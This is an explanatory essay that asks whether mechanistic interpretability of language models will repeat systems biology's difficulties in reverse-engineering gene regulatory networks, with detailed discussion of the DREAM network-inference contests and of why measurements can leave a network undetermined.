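# Can mechanistic interpretability succeed where systems biology struggled to reverse-engineer regulatory networks?

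## The two fields and the argument that connects them

Systems biology and mechanistic interpretability both try to explain what a large network does by finding its working parts and the connections between them. Systems biologists study networks of molecules in living cells, including those that switch genes on and off. Interpretability researchers study artificial neural networks, the mathematical structures behind language models. Systems biology is about two decades older, and its attempts to recover whole gene networks from data went badly. Critics of interpretability can cite those attempts as a forecast of how interpretability will go. Others see biology as evidence that people can understand evolved systems if they study them closely enough.

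### How a cell regulates its genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. To use it, the cell copies the gene into a short-lived molecule, messenger RNA (mRNA), and then builds the protein from that copy. Gene expression is how actively the cell reads a gene, and biologists usually measure it by the amount of mRNA. Transcription factors control much of this expression. They are proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular genes. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors for some 4,500 protein-coding genes, according to John Wentworth's *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* (2019).

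A standard example is the way *E. coli* handles lactose. The bacterium grows better on glucose, and it makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce. Two transcription factors produce this behaviour. A repressor binds to the DNA beside the lactose genes and stops the cell from reading them. When lactose enters the cell, one of its by-products binds to the repressor, which then releases the DNA. An activator makes the cell read the same genes faster, but it binds to the DNA only when glucose runs low. The genes are therefore highly expressed only when the repressor is off the DNA and the activator is on it.

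Biologists can check this account with a knock-out, which disables one gene (a knock-down only reduces its activity). As the account predicts, bacteria without a working repressor gene make the lactose proteins even when there is no lactose, and bacteria without the activator make very little of them even when lactose is the only sugar available.

Transcription factors are proteins, so genes encode them, and other transcription factors regulate those genes. If factors X and Y each block the gene for Z, then Z builds up only when both are absent, and the three together behave like a NOR logic gate. A gene regulatory network is the whole set of such influences in a cell. Network inference is the attempt to compute that set from measurements, typically the expression of thousands of genes under many conditions.

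Knock-outs often give less clear results than in the lactose case. In *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), Mellis and Raj describe the gene *elt-2*, which looked like the master regulator of gut formation in a small worm. Worms without it still made a reasonable start on growing a gut. Removing both *elt-2* and a second gene, *elt-7*, did far more damage, but some well-formed gut cells still appeared among the defective ones.

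### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and draw on different earlier positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process the information at each position through many simple units called neurons. The model then gives a probability for every possible next token.

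A network's weights fix how strongly one unit affects another, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights for a particular input. Training sets the weights, so engineers don't choose them by hand. The weights start at random values, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly works out how a small change in each one would alter the model's prediction error, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) includes a comparison with a tomato plant, whose grower waters it and weeds around it without learning how it works.

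One artificial neuron can reproduce the lactose rule. Let *L* be 1 when lactose is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *G* do the same for glucose. A neuron with weights of +1 and −1 and a fixed offset of −0.5 computes max(0, *L* − *G* − 0.5). Its activation is 0.5 when there is lactose without glucose, and zero in the other three cases. Neurons in real language models take thousands of inputs, and most can't be described so simply. Many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for something identifiable.

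*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an explanation in these terms. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". The model could have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or it could have reached the answer through an intermediate step for Texas. The researchers found that features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin".

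Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the model. Silencing part of a trained network is called ablation, and replacing its activity with activity from elsewhere is called patching. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even this toy question has more than one path to its answer, a little like the worm's gut.

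Chris Olah, a founder of circuit research on neural networks, described both gene networks and neural networks as graphs of excitation and inhibition in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He also compared polysemantic neurons to genes that have several unrelated effects. But he warned that many of systems biology's methods for finding recurring wiring patterns assume sparse graphs, in which most pairs of nodes have no direct connection. Neural networks are not sparse by default, so these methods do not transfer easily.

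### What the two fields set out to do

The phrase "systems biology" dates from 1968. The field in its present form began in the late 1990s, when rapid DNA sequencing and automated measurement of molecular interactions produced data on a scale that required mathematical modelling (Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*).

Mellis and Raj distinguish small-scale from large-scale work in systems biology. Small-scale researchers borrowed their view of the cell from electrical engineering. They took one behaviour, such as the way *E. coli* adjusts how often it tumbles as it swims, wrote equations for the circuit behind it, and tested a prediction by changing a component. They hoped to assemble enough of these circuits into a quantitative model of a whole cell. Large-scale researchers measured thousands of genes or proteins at once and looked for order in the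 results. Genome-wide network inference belongs to this second style, and the pessimistic comparison with AI rests mostly on it.

Mechanistic interpretability took shape around 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can read. They studied image classifiers and found, for example, neurons that respond to curves. Many researchers later moved to transformers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand. They name systems biology and neuroscience among its inspirations. They also cite Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, in which an analyst tries to recover something like the source code from the machine code.

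That comparison is more optimistic than it looks. A compiled program comes from source code that a programmer wrote for some purpose, but a trained network never had source code.

### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik raised the question of whether biologists' methods could explain even a simple machine. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and his field was producing about 10,000 papers a year without making the subject much clearer. Biology seemed to have reached a stage at which "the more facts we learn the less we understand". To find out why, he imagined biologists applying their usual methods to a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that the box should play music.

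Lazebnik's biologists buy many working radios, open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which biologists name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds a different object that some radios need instead, and researchers dispute which object matters until somebody finds that it depends on a switch (evidently the one between FM and AM). The biologists eventually catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can then repair a radio that has a burnt-out part, but they have little chance of repairing one whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because that fault doesn't change how the parts look or connect.

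Lazebnik criticised the language biologists used to summarise their results. They drew diagrams of proteins joined by arrows, without quantities, and such diagrams rarely support a definite prediction. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the key value of each component, so any trained engineer can read it, calculate with it and recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device.

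Lazebnik's radio essay is fairly optimistic about understanding cells. He explicitly rejected the view that they are too complex for an engineer's approach. He argued that a method that fails on a simple system will hardly do better on a complicated one, and that the less people understand something, the more complex it looks. He ended by recommending systems biology. The essay therefore supports the criticism that taking parts out one by one is a poor way to understand a system, but not the claim that the system itself is impossible to understand.

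One weakness of the example is that a radio repairman succeeds partly because engineers built the radio from standard parts for known purposes. A trained network has an exact mathematical description, including every weight, and people still do not understand it. So a formal language is clearly not enough, though it may be necessary. Jonas and Kording later used a microprocessor instead of a radio and tried neuroscientists' methods on it, and *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* extends the question to language models.

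In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* (2022), the AI researcher David Krueger distinguished engineering from reverse engineering. In his simplified picture, engineers start with AI systems that people understand and try to make them more capable. Reverse engineers start with capable systems that people do not understand, such as deep neural networks, and try to make sense of them. Krueger thought that commercial and strategic competition favours reverse engineering, since the capable systems already exist, but that engineering is better for safety.

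Krueger also doubted that reverse engineering avoids the hardest problem, which is people's limited ability to take in a full explanation of a sufficiently complex system, whether they design it or reverse-engineer it. Recognising a good mechanism might be easier than inventing one, much as checking a solution can be easier than finding it, but this helps only if researchers can reliably tell a good interpretation from a bad one. A commenter replied that a large, carefully documented program also contains bugs and interactions that its designers never intended, so some reverse engineering would still be necessary. The reply seems right, but it doesn't resolve Krueger's doubt, because a person debugging documented code can compare it with what its designers intended.

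### The pessimistic argument

The following argument for expecting interpretability to repeat the history of systems biology is reconstructed from claims that different people have made for different purposes.

1. Blind optimisation shaped both kinds of network: natural selection shaped gene regulatory networks, and gradient descent shaped trained networks. Neither process worked for the benefit of a reader.
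2. Systems biologists did not recover reliable circuits on the scale of whole genomes.
3. The cause lies in such networks themselves, and not only in poor measurement.

Therefore circuit-level explanation of large trained networks will probably fail too.

Many people accept that regulatory networks and neural networks both arise from blind optimisation, including some who reject the conclusion drawn from it. Lindsey and colleagues compare training with evolution because both are simple processes with intricate products, and then reverse-engineer a model. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, adapting a famous line about evolution, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Frank's *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II* (2024) goes further and calls natural selection one type of learning algorithm.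 The comparison should be judged by how closely the two processes agree in detail. Gradient descent adjusts every weight using a computed slope, whereas evolution keeps or discards random mutations, and this difference could produce different kinds of structure.

Mellis and Raj wrote that large-scale work in systems biology had "cataloged increasing complexity rather than reduced it". The most direct evidence comes from the DREAM challenges, in which teams inferred gene networks and the organisers scored them against withheld answers. Those scores have to be weighed against the individual circuits that biologists did work out, because a field can explain many parts of a genome's regulatory network without mapping all of it.

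Most of the disagreement is about why systems biology struggled. If biologists failed because mRNA measurements are noisy and experiments are few, we can infer little from their failure about trained networks, where a researcher can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. But Mellis and Raj thought that the messiness was a fundamental feature of biological regulation. Their best illustration is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in the 1990s, using a genetic algorithm, which imitates mutation and selection. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit of 100 elements could tell a low tone from a high one, but it was hard to explain how. Thompson froze every element that made no difference to its performance. Five of the remaining elements had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet freezing them made it perform worse. The circuit also worked less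 well in another part of the same chip.

Thompson's chip is good evidence that blind optimisation can produce a working circuit without recognisable modules, the largely independent groups of components that engineers rely on. The chip's strangest property, that its evolved circuit relied on physical effects missing from the wiring diagram, carries over less well to trained networks. A network's output follows from its weights, its input and the arithmetic, so a description of these leaves out nothing comparable.

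Other arguments for the same premise concern AI directly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott write that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed so large a model. This argument is stronger against a short explanation of the whole model than against an explanation of one behaviour, though they add that compression loses the rare cases, where much of the danger lies. *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience and machine learning in The Transmitter, cites mathematical results on finding circuits, which show that the number of interventions needed for full understanding grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. That worst case is taken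 over all possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier to understand.

Two kinds of evidence could settle whether systems biology struggled because regulatory networks are inherently hard to reverse-engineer or because its measurements were inadequate. The first is whether better data and more interventions make inferred gene networks reliable. The second is how well researchers can reverse-engineer systems they can observe completely.

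### The opposite argument

Wentworth once held the pessimistic view of both cells and neural networks, and gave it up largely because of a textbook on biological circuits by the systems biologist Uri Alon. In the same form as before, his argument is roughly this:

1. Selection for function shaped both kinds of network, so their wiring is far from arbitrary.
2. Only a few designs perform a given function reliably, and blind optimisation keeps arriving at them.
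3. People can understand those designs, although nobody made them to be understood.

Therefore circuit-level explanation of trained networks can succeed.

Pessimists and optimists both argue from the fact that selection shaped these networks. Pessimists stress that selection never favored designs for being easy to understand, while optimists stress that it eliminated designs that did not work. These claims can both be true of the same network. A cell might consist of small circuits that a student can learn in an afternoon, but with so many circuits joined together and so many side effects that nobody can follow the whole. Wentworth's argument is strongest for the small circuits, and extending it to a large trained network needs separate support.

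Researchers can measure how tightly function constrains wiring. Biologists compare real gene networks with random ones to see whether small wiring patterns, called motifs, appear more often than expected by chance. AI researchers compare models that different teams trained separately. Olah reported that the same features and circuits form repeatedly, and likened this to bats and dolphins evolving echolocation independently.

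The claim that people can understand the designs rests on worked examples, such as the lactose genes and the Dallas prompt, in which an account of the parts correctly predicted the result of an intervention. Such examples are published because somebody solved them, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own selection a biased sample. The share of a network's behaviour that such explanations cover therefore matters more than how convincing the best ones are.

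## What the DREAM challenges found about inferring gene networks

The pessimistic argument depends on the claim that systems biologists did not recover reliable circuits at the scale of whole genomes. For years nobody could check this. The number of published network inference methods was doubling every two years, and the researchers who compared the methods had often invented one themselves. A group of systems biologists therefore started the DREAM project (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods). It ran annual contests in which teams received measurements from a hidden network and tried to infer its links.

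DREAM took its format from CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Gene networks are harder to use this way because no single experiment reveals a whole network the way X-ray crystallography reveals a protein's structure. Contestants might recognise a famous network, but the organisers would have no answers to mark against if they chose an obscure one. So they simulated some networks on a computer, and for others they used real measurements with the gene names removed.

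### How to score a guessed network

In the gene-network contests, each team ranked the possible links from one gene to another, from most to least confident. A network of *N* genes has *N*(*N* − 1) possible links, leaving aside genes that regulate themselves. One of the simulated networks, taken from the known *E. coli* network, has 100 genes and 9,900 possible links. Only 125 of these are real, so a link picked at random has about a 1.3% chance of being real.

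The organisers compared each ranking with a gold standard, their list of true links. The gold standard is the complete network for a simulation, but for a real organism it contains only the links that biologists have good evidence for.

Turning a ranking into a network requires a cutoff, with every link ranked above it treated as a prediction. Precision is the share of predicted links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that are predicted. If a team predicts 100 links for the 125-link network and 60 are correct, its precision is 60/100, or 0.60, and its recall is 60/125, or 0.48. Moving the cutoff further down the list can raise recall but never lower it, and it usually lowers precision.

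The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes a ranking's accuracy across every possible cut. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut moves down the list. A perfect ranking has an AUPR of 1, and a random one has an AUPR of about the share of possible links that are real, which is 0.013 here.

Many results also include a second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC can make a poor network look good when true links are rare. A method that accepts only 5% of the 9,775 false links in the 100-gene network still predicts about 489 false links, nearly four times the number of true links in the network.

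### DREAM3: simulated networks and abundant data

The third round of contests, DREAM3, took place in 2008. Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010), in *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference*, analysed the 390 predictions that 29 teams submitted for 15 simulated networks of 10, 50 or 100 genes. The organisers took these networks from larger known gene networks in *E. coli* and yeast, and used differential equations to simulate how much mRNA and protein each gene produced. The teams did not know which networks they had been given, and the organisers scored the predictions without knowing which methods had produced them.

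The teams had far better data than biologists usually get. For each gene, they received the mRNA levels of all genes after that gene was knocked out and after it was knocked down. They also received time series of the network recovering from a disturbance, 46 for each 100-gene network. The organisers added moderate random noise and withheld the protein levels, since most real experiments of this kind measure only mRNA.

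Even so, 11 of the 29 methods did no better on average than randomly ordered lists. Inexperience may explain some of this, but Marbach and colleagues found well-known practitioners at every level of the ranking. The general type of method didn't predict success either, because each common approach appeared both among the top five and among the failures. The researchers concluded that reliable inference from gene expression data "remains an unsolved problem".

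The organisers also tested a respected algorithm that had featured in several prominent publications. Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* that the algorithm, which they declined to name, did no better than chance. It looked for pairs of genes whose activity rises and falls together across many conditions, and the simulated data contained hardly any such signal. They concluded that an algorithm should be trusted only on the kind of data that inspired it.

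A team from Yale University won at all three network sizes, mostly by means of a very simple idea. If knocking out gene A changes the expression of gene B by more than the noise would, draw a link from A to B. The organisers found that an even simpler version would have done about as well. For each pair of genes it computes

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the expression of B in the strain without A, *μ* is the average expression of B across all strains, and *σ* is its standard deviation. If B averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and falls to 0.20 when A is missing, then *z* is −6. The method ranks links by the size of *z*, ignoring the sign. Marbach and colleagues' supplementary analysis shows that it would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks.

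In *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, Passemiers, Moreau and Raimondi (2022) later measured how much these knock-outs mattered. On the first of the 100-gene networks, knock-out *z*-scores reached an AUPR of 0.692. GENIE3, a much more sophisticated method that won later DREAM contests, scored 0.019 on the same data. GENIE3 learns to predict each gene's expression from that of the others, and treats a gene that an experimenter has disabled like any other. When Passemiers and colleagues removed the knock-out experiments from the data, every method they tested did poorly, including their own.

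Newer algorithms have not made up for missing interventions. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) compares several recent methods on time series from the same 100-gene networks. The best method had an average AUPR of 0.113, while the *z*-scores had AUPRs from 0.445 to 0.854 across the five networks.

The *z*-scores succeeded partly because of how the networks were simulated. The networks had no feedback loops, and knocking out a gene affected its direct targets much more than genes further downstream. Real cells fit these conditions less well. They also regulate genes in ways that the simulation left out, such as by modifying proteins after making them, and Marbach and colleagues expected most methods to do worse on real cells.

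### Three mistakes on three genes

Many teams made the same mistakes, which partly explains the low scores. Marbach and colleagues examined how each method handled small groups of genes and found three patterns in these mistakes.

The fan-out error arises when gene A regulates both B and C. The expression of B and C then tends to rise and fall together, and many methods wrongly infer from this correlation that one regulates the other.

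In a cascade, gene A regulates gene B, and B regulates gene C, so knocking out A also changes C, through B. The cascade error is to infer a direct link from A to C. The Yale team was especially prone to this error because its main method treated any change after a knock-out as a direct effect.

The fan-in error occurs with genes that have several regulators. If A and B both activate C, and either is enough, then knocking out A may leave C almost unchanged because B still activates it, so the method misses a real link. The worm's gut genes *elt-2* and *elt-7* posed a similar problem. Among the DREAM3 entries, the method that finished fourth on the 100-gene networks typically ranked links from a gene's only regulator above 97% of the list. For genes with nine regulators, the figure was 46%, no better than guessing. Only the winning method worked well for genes with many regulators.

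Prill and colleagues checked how many of the teams' errors came from fan-outs and cascades. In the 100-gene network with 125 links, 51 of the 98 most commonly predicted false links either joined two genes with a common regulator or skipped the middle gene of a cascade. Only 920 of the other 9,677 possible false links did so. About half of the most common mistakes were misreadings of a real relationship between two genes. Less noisy measurements would not necessarily have prevented them, because B and C do vary together in a fan-out, and A does influence C in a cascade.

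### Good predictions without a network

In another DREAM3 task, teams had to predict protein measurements rather than infer a network. Researchers had treated healthy and cancerous human liver cells with various combinations of a chemical stimulus and a drug that blocks one signalling protein. Teams saw the measurements for 57 combinations and had to predict them for seven more.

Only four teams entered, and both winning teams used general statistical methods. One treated the task as filling in missing entries in a table, and the other looked for measurements with similar profiles and used their values. Neither team modelled a signalling network or used existing biological knowledge about one, although the organisers had left the protein names visible so that teams could consult the literature.

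With so few entries, this is weak evidence about which approach is best in general, but it shows that a model can predict how cells will respond to an intervention without identifying any circuit. Prill and colleagues had hoped to learn some biology from the contest, and wrote that the models so far were either predictive or interpretable, but not both. The later Virtual Cell Challenge likewise requires predicted measurements but no wiring diagram.

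### DREAM5: a bacterium, a yeast and a simulation

DREAM5 was a larger test, and it used real organisms. Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, compared 35 methods, 29 from contestants and six standard tools that the organisers ran themselves. The *E. coli* data came from 805 microarrays, each of which measures the mRNA of thousands of genes at once, and covered 4,297 genes under 487 conditions. The yeast data came from 536 microarrays and covered 5,667 genes under 321 conditions. The third data set was simulated, with 1,643 genes and 805 microarrays, and its wiring came largely from the known *E. coli* network.

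The organisers hid the names of the organisms and genes, but told the teams which genes might encode transcription factors. The *E. coli* gold standard contained 2,066 links with strong experimental support. For yeast links, they required evidence that the transcription factor binds DNA near the target gene and that related species have kept the binding site.

In *TIGRESS*, Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012) report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for the three teams with the best overall results. Their own entry, TIGRESS, repeatedly fits a regression to altered versions of the data and keeps the transcription factors the regression selects most consistently. The ANOVA-based method looks for statistical dependence between a transcription factor and a target, and gives extra weight to experiments that changed the transcription factor directly.

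| Method | Simulation | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| ANOVA-based method | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| TIGRESS | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 |

The same three methods performed close to chance on yeast, with AUROC values of 0.517 to 0.519, where 0.5 is chance. They did better than chance on *E. coli* but still ranked most true links below a large number of false ones. Performance on the simulation also predicted performance in cells poorly. After the contest, Haury and colleagues tuned TIGRESS on the simulated network and raised its AUPR there to 0.320, but the tuned version did slightly worse than the original on *E. coli*.

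No method was best on all three networks. Marbach and colleagues also found that performance varied widely among methods of the same type. For example, several teams used the same form of regression, but their results depended heavily on whether they refitted it to many random samples of the data. A biologist studying a new organism would have had no good way to choose a method in advance.

The earlier mistakes also persisted. Methods that measured the dependence between pairs of genes were better at finding feed-forward loops, in which A regulates B and both regulate C, but they were also more likely to add a false link from A to C in a simple cascade. Regression methods tended to do the reverse. The two patterns differ only by that link, so a method that tends to include it will get many cascades wrong, and one that tends to omit it will miss real loops.

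### Pooling the methods

Since the methods made different mistakes, the organisers tried combining their predictions. They averaged the ranks that all the teams had given each possible link, then sorted the links by that average. Suppose two methods rank a true link third and fifth, for an average of 4. If they rank a false link first and fortieth, its average is 20.5, so the true link comes out ahead.

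This pooled list, which Marbach and colleagues called the community network, ranked first on the simulation, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast among the 35 methods. No single method was as good overall. Pooling as few as five randomly chosen methods usually improved the results, and combining different types of methods worked better than combining similar ones. This makes sense because averaging cancels the errors that methods make independently but preserves shared ones. Pooling also couldn't supply a signal missing from the data, and the yeast results stayed poor.

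The organisers kept the top 1,688 links from the *E. coli* list, with an estimated precision of about 50%. This is compatible with an AUPR of around 0.1, because AUPR covers the whole list and precision is highest near the top. If a list keeps a precision of about 50% down to some point and has an AUPR of 0.1, it can have recovered at most about a fifth of the known links by that point. The *E. coli* network was therefore a useful source of leads but far from complete.

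The organisers then tested 53 of the predicted links missing from the gold standard, covering five transcription factors. For each factor, they used a chemical known to activate it, such as adenine for PurR. A predicted target passed if the chemical changed its expression in normal bacteria but had little or no effect in bacteria without the factor. Of the 53 predictions, 23 passed.

The results varied widely between factors. For PurR, which regulates the making of some DNA building blocks, 10 of 12 predicted targets passed. For RhaR, which controls digestion of the sugar rhamnose, none did. Marbach and colleagues pointed out that many of the experiments in the data set would have affected PurR's targets, while none had tested growth on rhamnose. A network inferred from a collection of experiments is likely to be blank or wrong for the parts of the cell those experiments never disturbed.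 This can't be the whole explanation, though, because four of seven predicted targets of the copper-sensing factor CueR passed even though no experiment had tested the response to copper.

### Why yeast was harder

Almost all the methods assumed that when a cell makes more mRNA for a transcription factor, the mRNA of the factor's targets changes too. Marbach and colleagues found that this was true of *E. coli* but not of yeast. They suggested that yeast relies more on regulation that mRNA measurements miss. For example, a cell can keep a steady supply of a transcription factor and activate it by modifying the protein, so the targets respond even though the factor's own mRNA doesn't change. No method can infer such a link from the mRNA of the factor and its targets alone. Marbach and colleagues proposed adding other kinds of data, such as DNA sequences and direct measurements of where transcription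 factors bind.

The *E. coli* and yeast results are not fully comparable. Experiments that altered a particular transcription factor produced 67 of the *E. coli* measurements but only three of the yeast measurements. Knock-outs helped a lot in DREAM3, so the choice of experiments probably explains some of the gap in accuracy. The yeast gold standard was also less complete.

Researchers were still testing new methods on the DREAM5 data a decade later. *Gene regulatory network inference using mixed-norms regularized multivariate model with covariance selection* compares several new methods with the contest's three leading entries and with more recent algorithms. The new methods scored slightly higher than the best of these on AUROC, while etePORTIA, a method by Passemiers and colleagues, scored slightly higher on AUPR.

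### Were the answer keys at fault?

An obvious objection is that the contests penalised teams for predicting real links that biologists hadn't yet confirmed. *Gene regulatory network inference using PLS-based methods* argues that biologists can never assume an organism's list of confirmed links is complete, however well studied the organism is. The organisers reduced the problem by ignoring predictions about genes with no confirmed links. But teams still lost marks for predicting a real, undiscovered link between two well-studied genes.

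The laboratory tests suggest that this happened often. All 53 predictions were absent from the gold standard, and 43% of them passed. If the five transcription factors were typical, the true precision of the *E. coli* network could be as high as about 70%, but they may not have been, because the organisers chose factors with at least eight new predictions each. A cascade error could also pass the test, because deleting PurR would abolish a gene's response even if PurR acts on that gene only through another gene.

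Haury and colleagues defend the methods differently. They examined the false links that TIGRESS predicted for *E. coli* and found that an unusually large share joined genes only two steps apart in the known network, mostly pairs with a common regulator. They called these sensible guesses and thought that some might be real links awaiting confirmation. Such guesses could help a biologist decide which genes to study together. But a wiring diagram should show which genes regulate which, and a list that confuses regulating a gene with sharing its regulator gets this wrong.

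An incomplete gold standard also can't explain the poor results on simulated networks, where the organizers knew every true link. The best of the three leading teams in DREAM5 had an AUPR of only 0.301 on the simulated network, and 11 of the DREAM3 methods did no better than chance. Missing links in the gold standards probably made the results for real organisms look worse than they were, especially for yeast, but the methods also did poorly when the gold standard was complete.

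DREAM3 also showed that the accuracy of a method's most confident predictions can be a poor guide to the rest of its network. Researchers who publish a new method often confirm a handful of these predictions in the laboratory, and readers take this as evidence for the rest. In one of the 100-gene networks, the winning team's first few predictions were wrong, but its precision then settled at about 0.7 for a long way down the list. The runner-up's first few were all correct, but its precision then collapsed, so a test of each team's top ten would have favoured the less accurate network.

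### HPN-DREAM: scoring by intervention

*Inferring causal molecular networks* (Hill, Heiser and colleagues, 2016) describes a later contest, HPN-DREAM, that avoided the need for a list of confirmed links. It concerned signalling networks, in which proteins alter one another's activity, often by attaching a phosphate group. Teams received measurements of about 45 such proteins in four breast cancer cell lines, each exposed to eight stimuli. That made 32 contexts, and the teams had to infer a separate network for each. They submitted more than 2,000 networks.

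The training data included experiments with drugs that block particular proteins. The organisers held back the results for one further drug, which blocks a protein called mTOR, and used them to identify which proteins changed in each context when the drug was present. They then followed the arrows out of mTOR in each submitted network and checked whether they led to those proteins. A network could not do well on this test just by linking proteins that vary together, because blocking one of two correlated proteins may leave the other unchanged.

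On average, about 12 of the 74 teams did significantly better than chance in each context. The best team had a mean AUROC of 0.78, and pooling all submissions gave 0.80. Hill and colleagues concluded that learning causal networks "may be feasible" even in complex mammalian cells. This is much more hopeful than the verdict on DREAM3. Some of the optimism is justified, because the cells were real, the test intervention was new to the teams, and some successful teams had used no prior biological knowledge.

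But the contest was also easier. Each network had about 45 proteins, compared with thousands of genes in DREAM5. The scoring did not distinguish direct from indirect effects, so a team lost nothing by drawing a direct link where one protein affected another only through intermediates. Hill and colleagues also said explicitly that by "feasible" they meant significantly better than chance, which is far from reliable.

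Teams could also see the protein names, which made a large difference. The second-place team ignored the measurements and submitted a network built from existing databases. The winners combined the same network with an analysis of the data. Another team combined that network with a different analysis and came 43rd. Much of the success therefore came from decades of earlier experiments on individual proteins. The measurements seemed to add most in cell lines that departed from the textbook picture, where a cancer researcher would most want a new network.

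### What "struggled" can fairly mean

The second premise of the pessimistic argument holds in a narrower form. Systems biologists did not reliably recover genome-wide regulatory networks from gene expression data. They produced a list of links for a well-studied bacterium, at least several hundred of which were probably right, but they recovered almost nothing in yeast.

The contests leave open the possibility that gene networks can be reconstructed. Most of the DREAM5 measurements came from experiments that altered the cell's surroundings or many genes at once. In DREAM3, which used simulated cells, teams had data from a separate knock-out of every gene, and a one-line formula recovered much of the network. Simulated cells are simpler than real ones, so this is only a hint that better experiments would help. Researchers later built CausalBench, a benchmark with large numbers of interventions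 in human cells, to test this idea.

The DREAM results are also worse for systems biology than the scores suggest, because the gene-network contests did not require a circuit-level explanation. Teams had to identify which genes regulate which, but earned no marks for saying whether a link raises or lowers expression, or how several regulators combine. A perfect entry for the lactose genes of *E. coli* would show that two transcription factors regulate them, but not that one represses them and the other activates them.

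## Why measurements can leave a gene network undetermined

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that these poor results come from regulatory networks themselves. Some of the causes clearly lie elsewhere, such as microarray noise, which is a fault in the data that a better instrument would reduce. Others belong to the network, such as the overlapping regulators behind the fan-in error. The DREAM scores don't separate the two.

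A gene network is identifiable from a certain kind of data if, given enough of that data, only one network fits. If several networks still fit equally well, more data of the same kind won't help, and even a better algorithm can only choose between them by making an extra assumption. Biologists then need a different kind of experiment.

### Three wirings with the same correlations

Suppose a biologist measures three genes, A, B and C, in many cells, and rescales each gene's expression to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the true network, A regulates B and B regulates C:

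B = 0.8 × A + noise

C = 0.8 × B + noise

The correlation between A and B is 0.8, and so is the correlation between B and C. The correlation between A and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The three correlations stay the same if both arrows are reversed, so that C regulates B and B regulates A, with the same strengths. They also stay the same if B regulates both A and C. If the noise follows a bell curve, the correlations contain everything the biologist can learn about the wiring from these measurements, so measuring another million cells would not help identify the right network.

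Observation rules out some wirings. For example, if A and C each regulated B without affecting one another, A and C would be uncorrelated. Statisticians call the set of wirings that observation can't tell apart a Markov equivalence class. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) explains that interventions can make that set smaller.

The table shows what happens when an experimenter holds one gene at one unit below its average.

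| True wiring | Lower A | Lower B | Lower C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B falls 0.8, C falls 0.64 | C falls 0.8 | No change |
| C → B → A | No change | A falls 0.8 | B falls 0.8, A falls 0.64 |
| A ← B → C | No change | A and C fall 0.8 | No change |

Lowering B distinguishes all three wirings in one experiment. Lowering A would identify the first wiring but would not distinguish the other two, so the choice of gene matters as well as the number of experiments.

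A direct link from A to C, in addition to the route through B, is harder to detect. Lowering A still affects both other genes, and lowering B still affects C. Only the sizes of these effects differ. Without the direct link, A's effect on C must be exactly 0.64. That rule holds only if the equations are linear, but real genes often respond weakly up to a threshold and then level off. A safer test is to hold B fixed while lowering A and see whether C still changes, but this requires controlling two genes at once.

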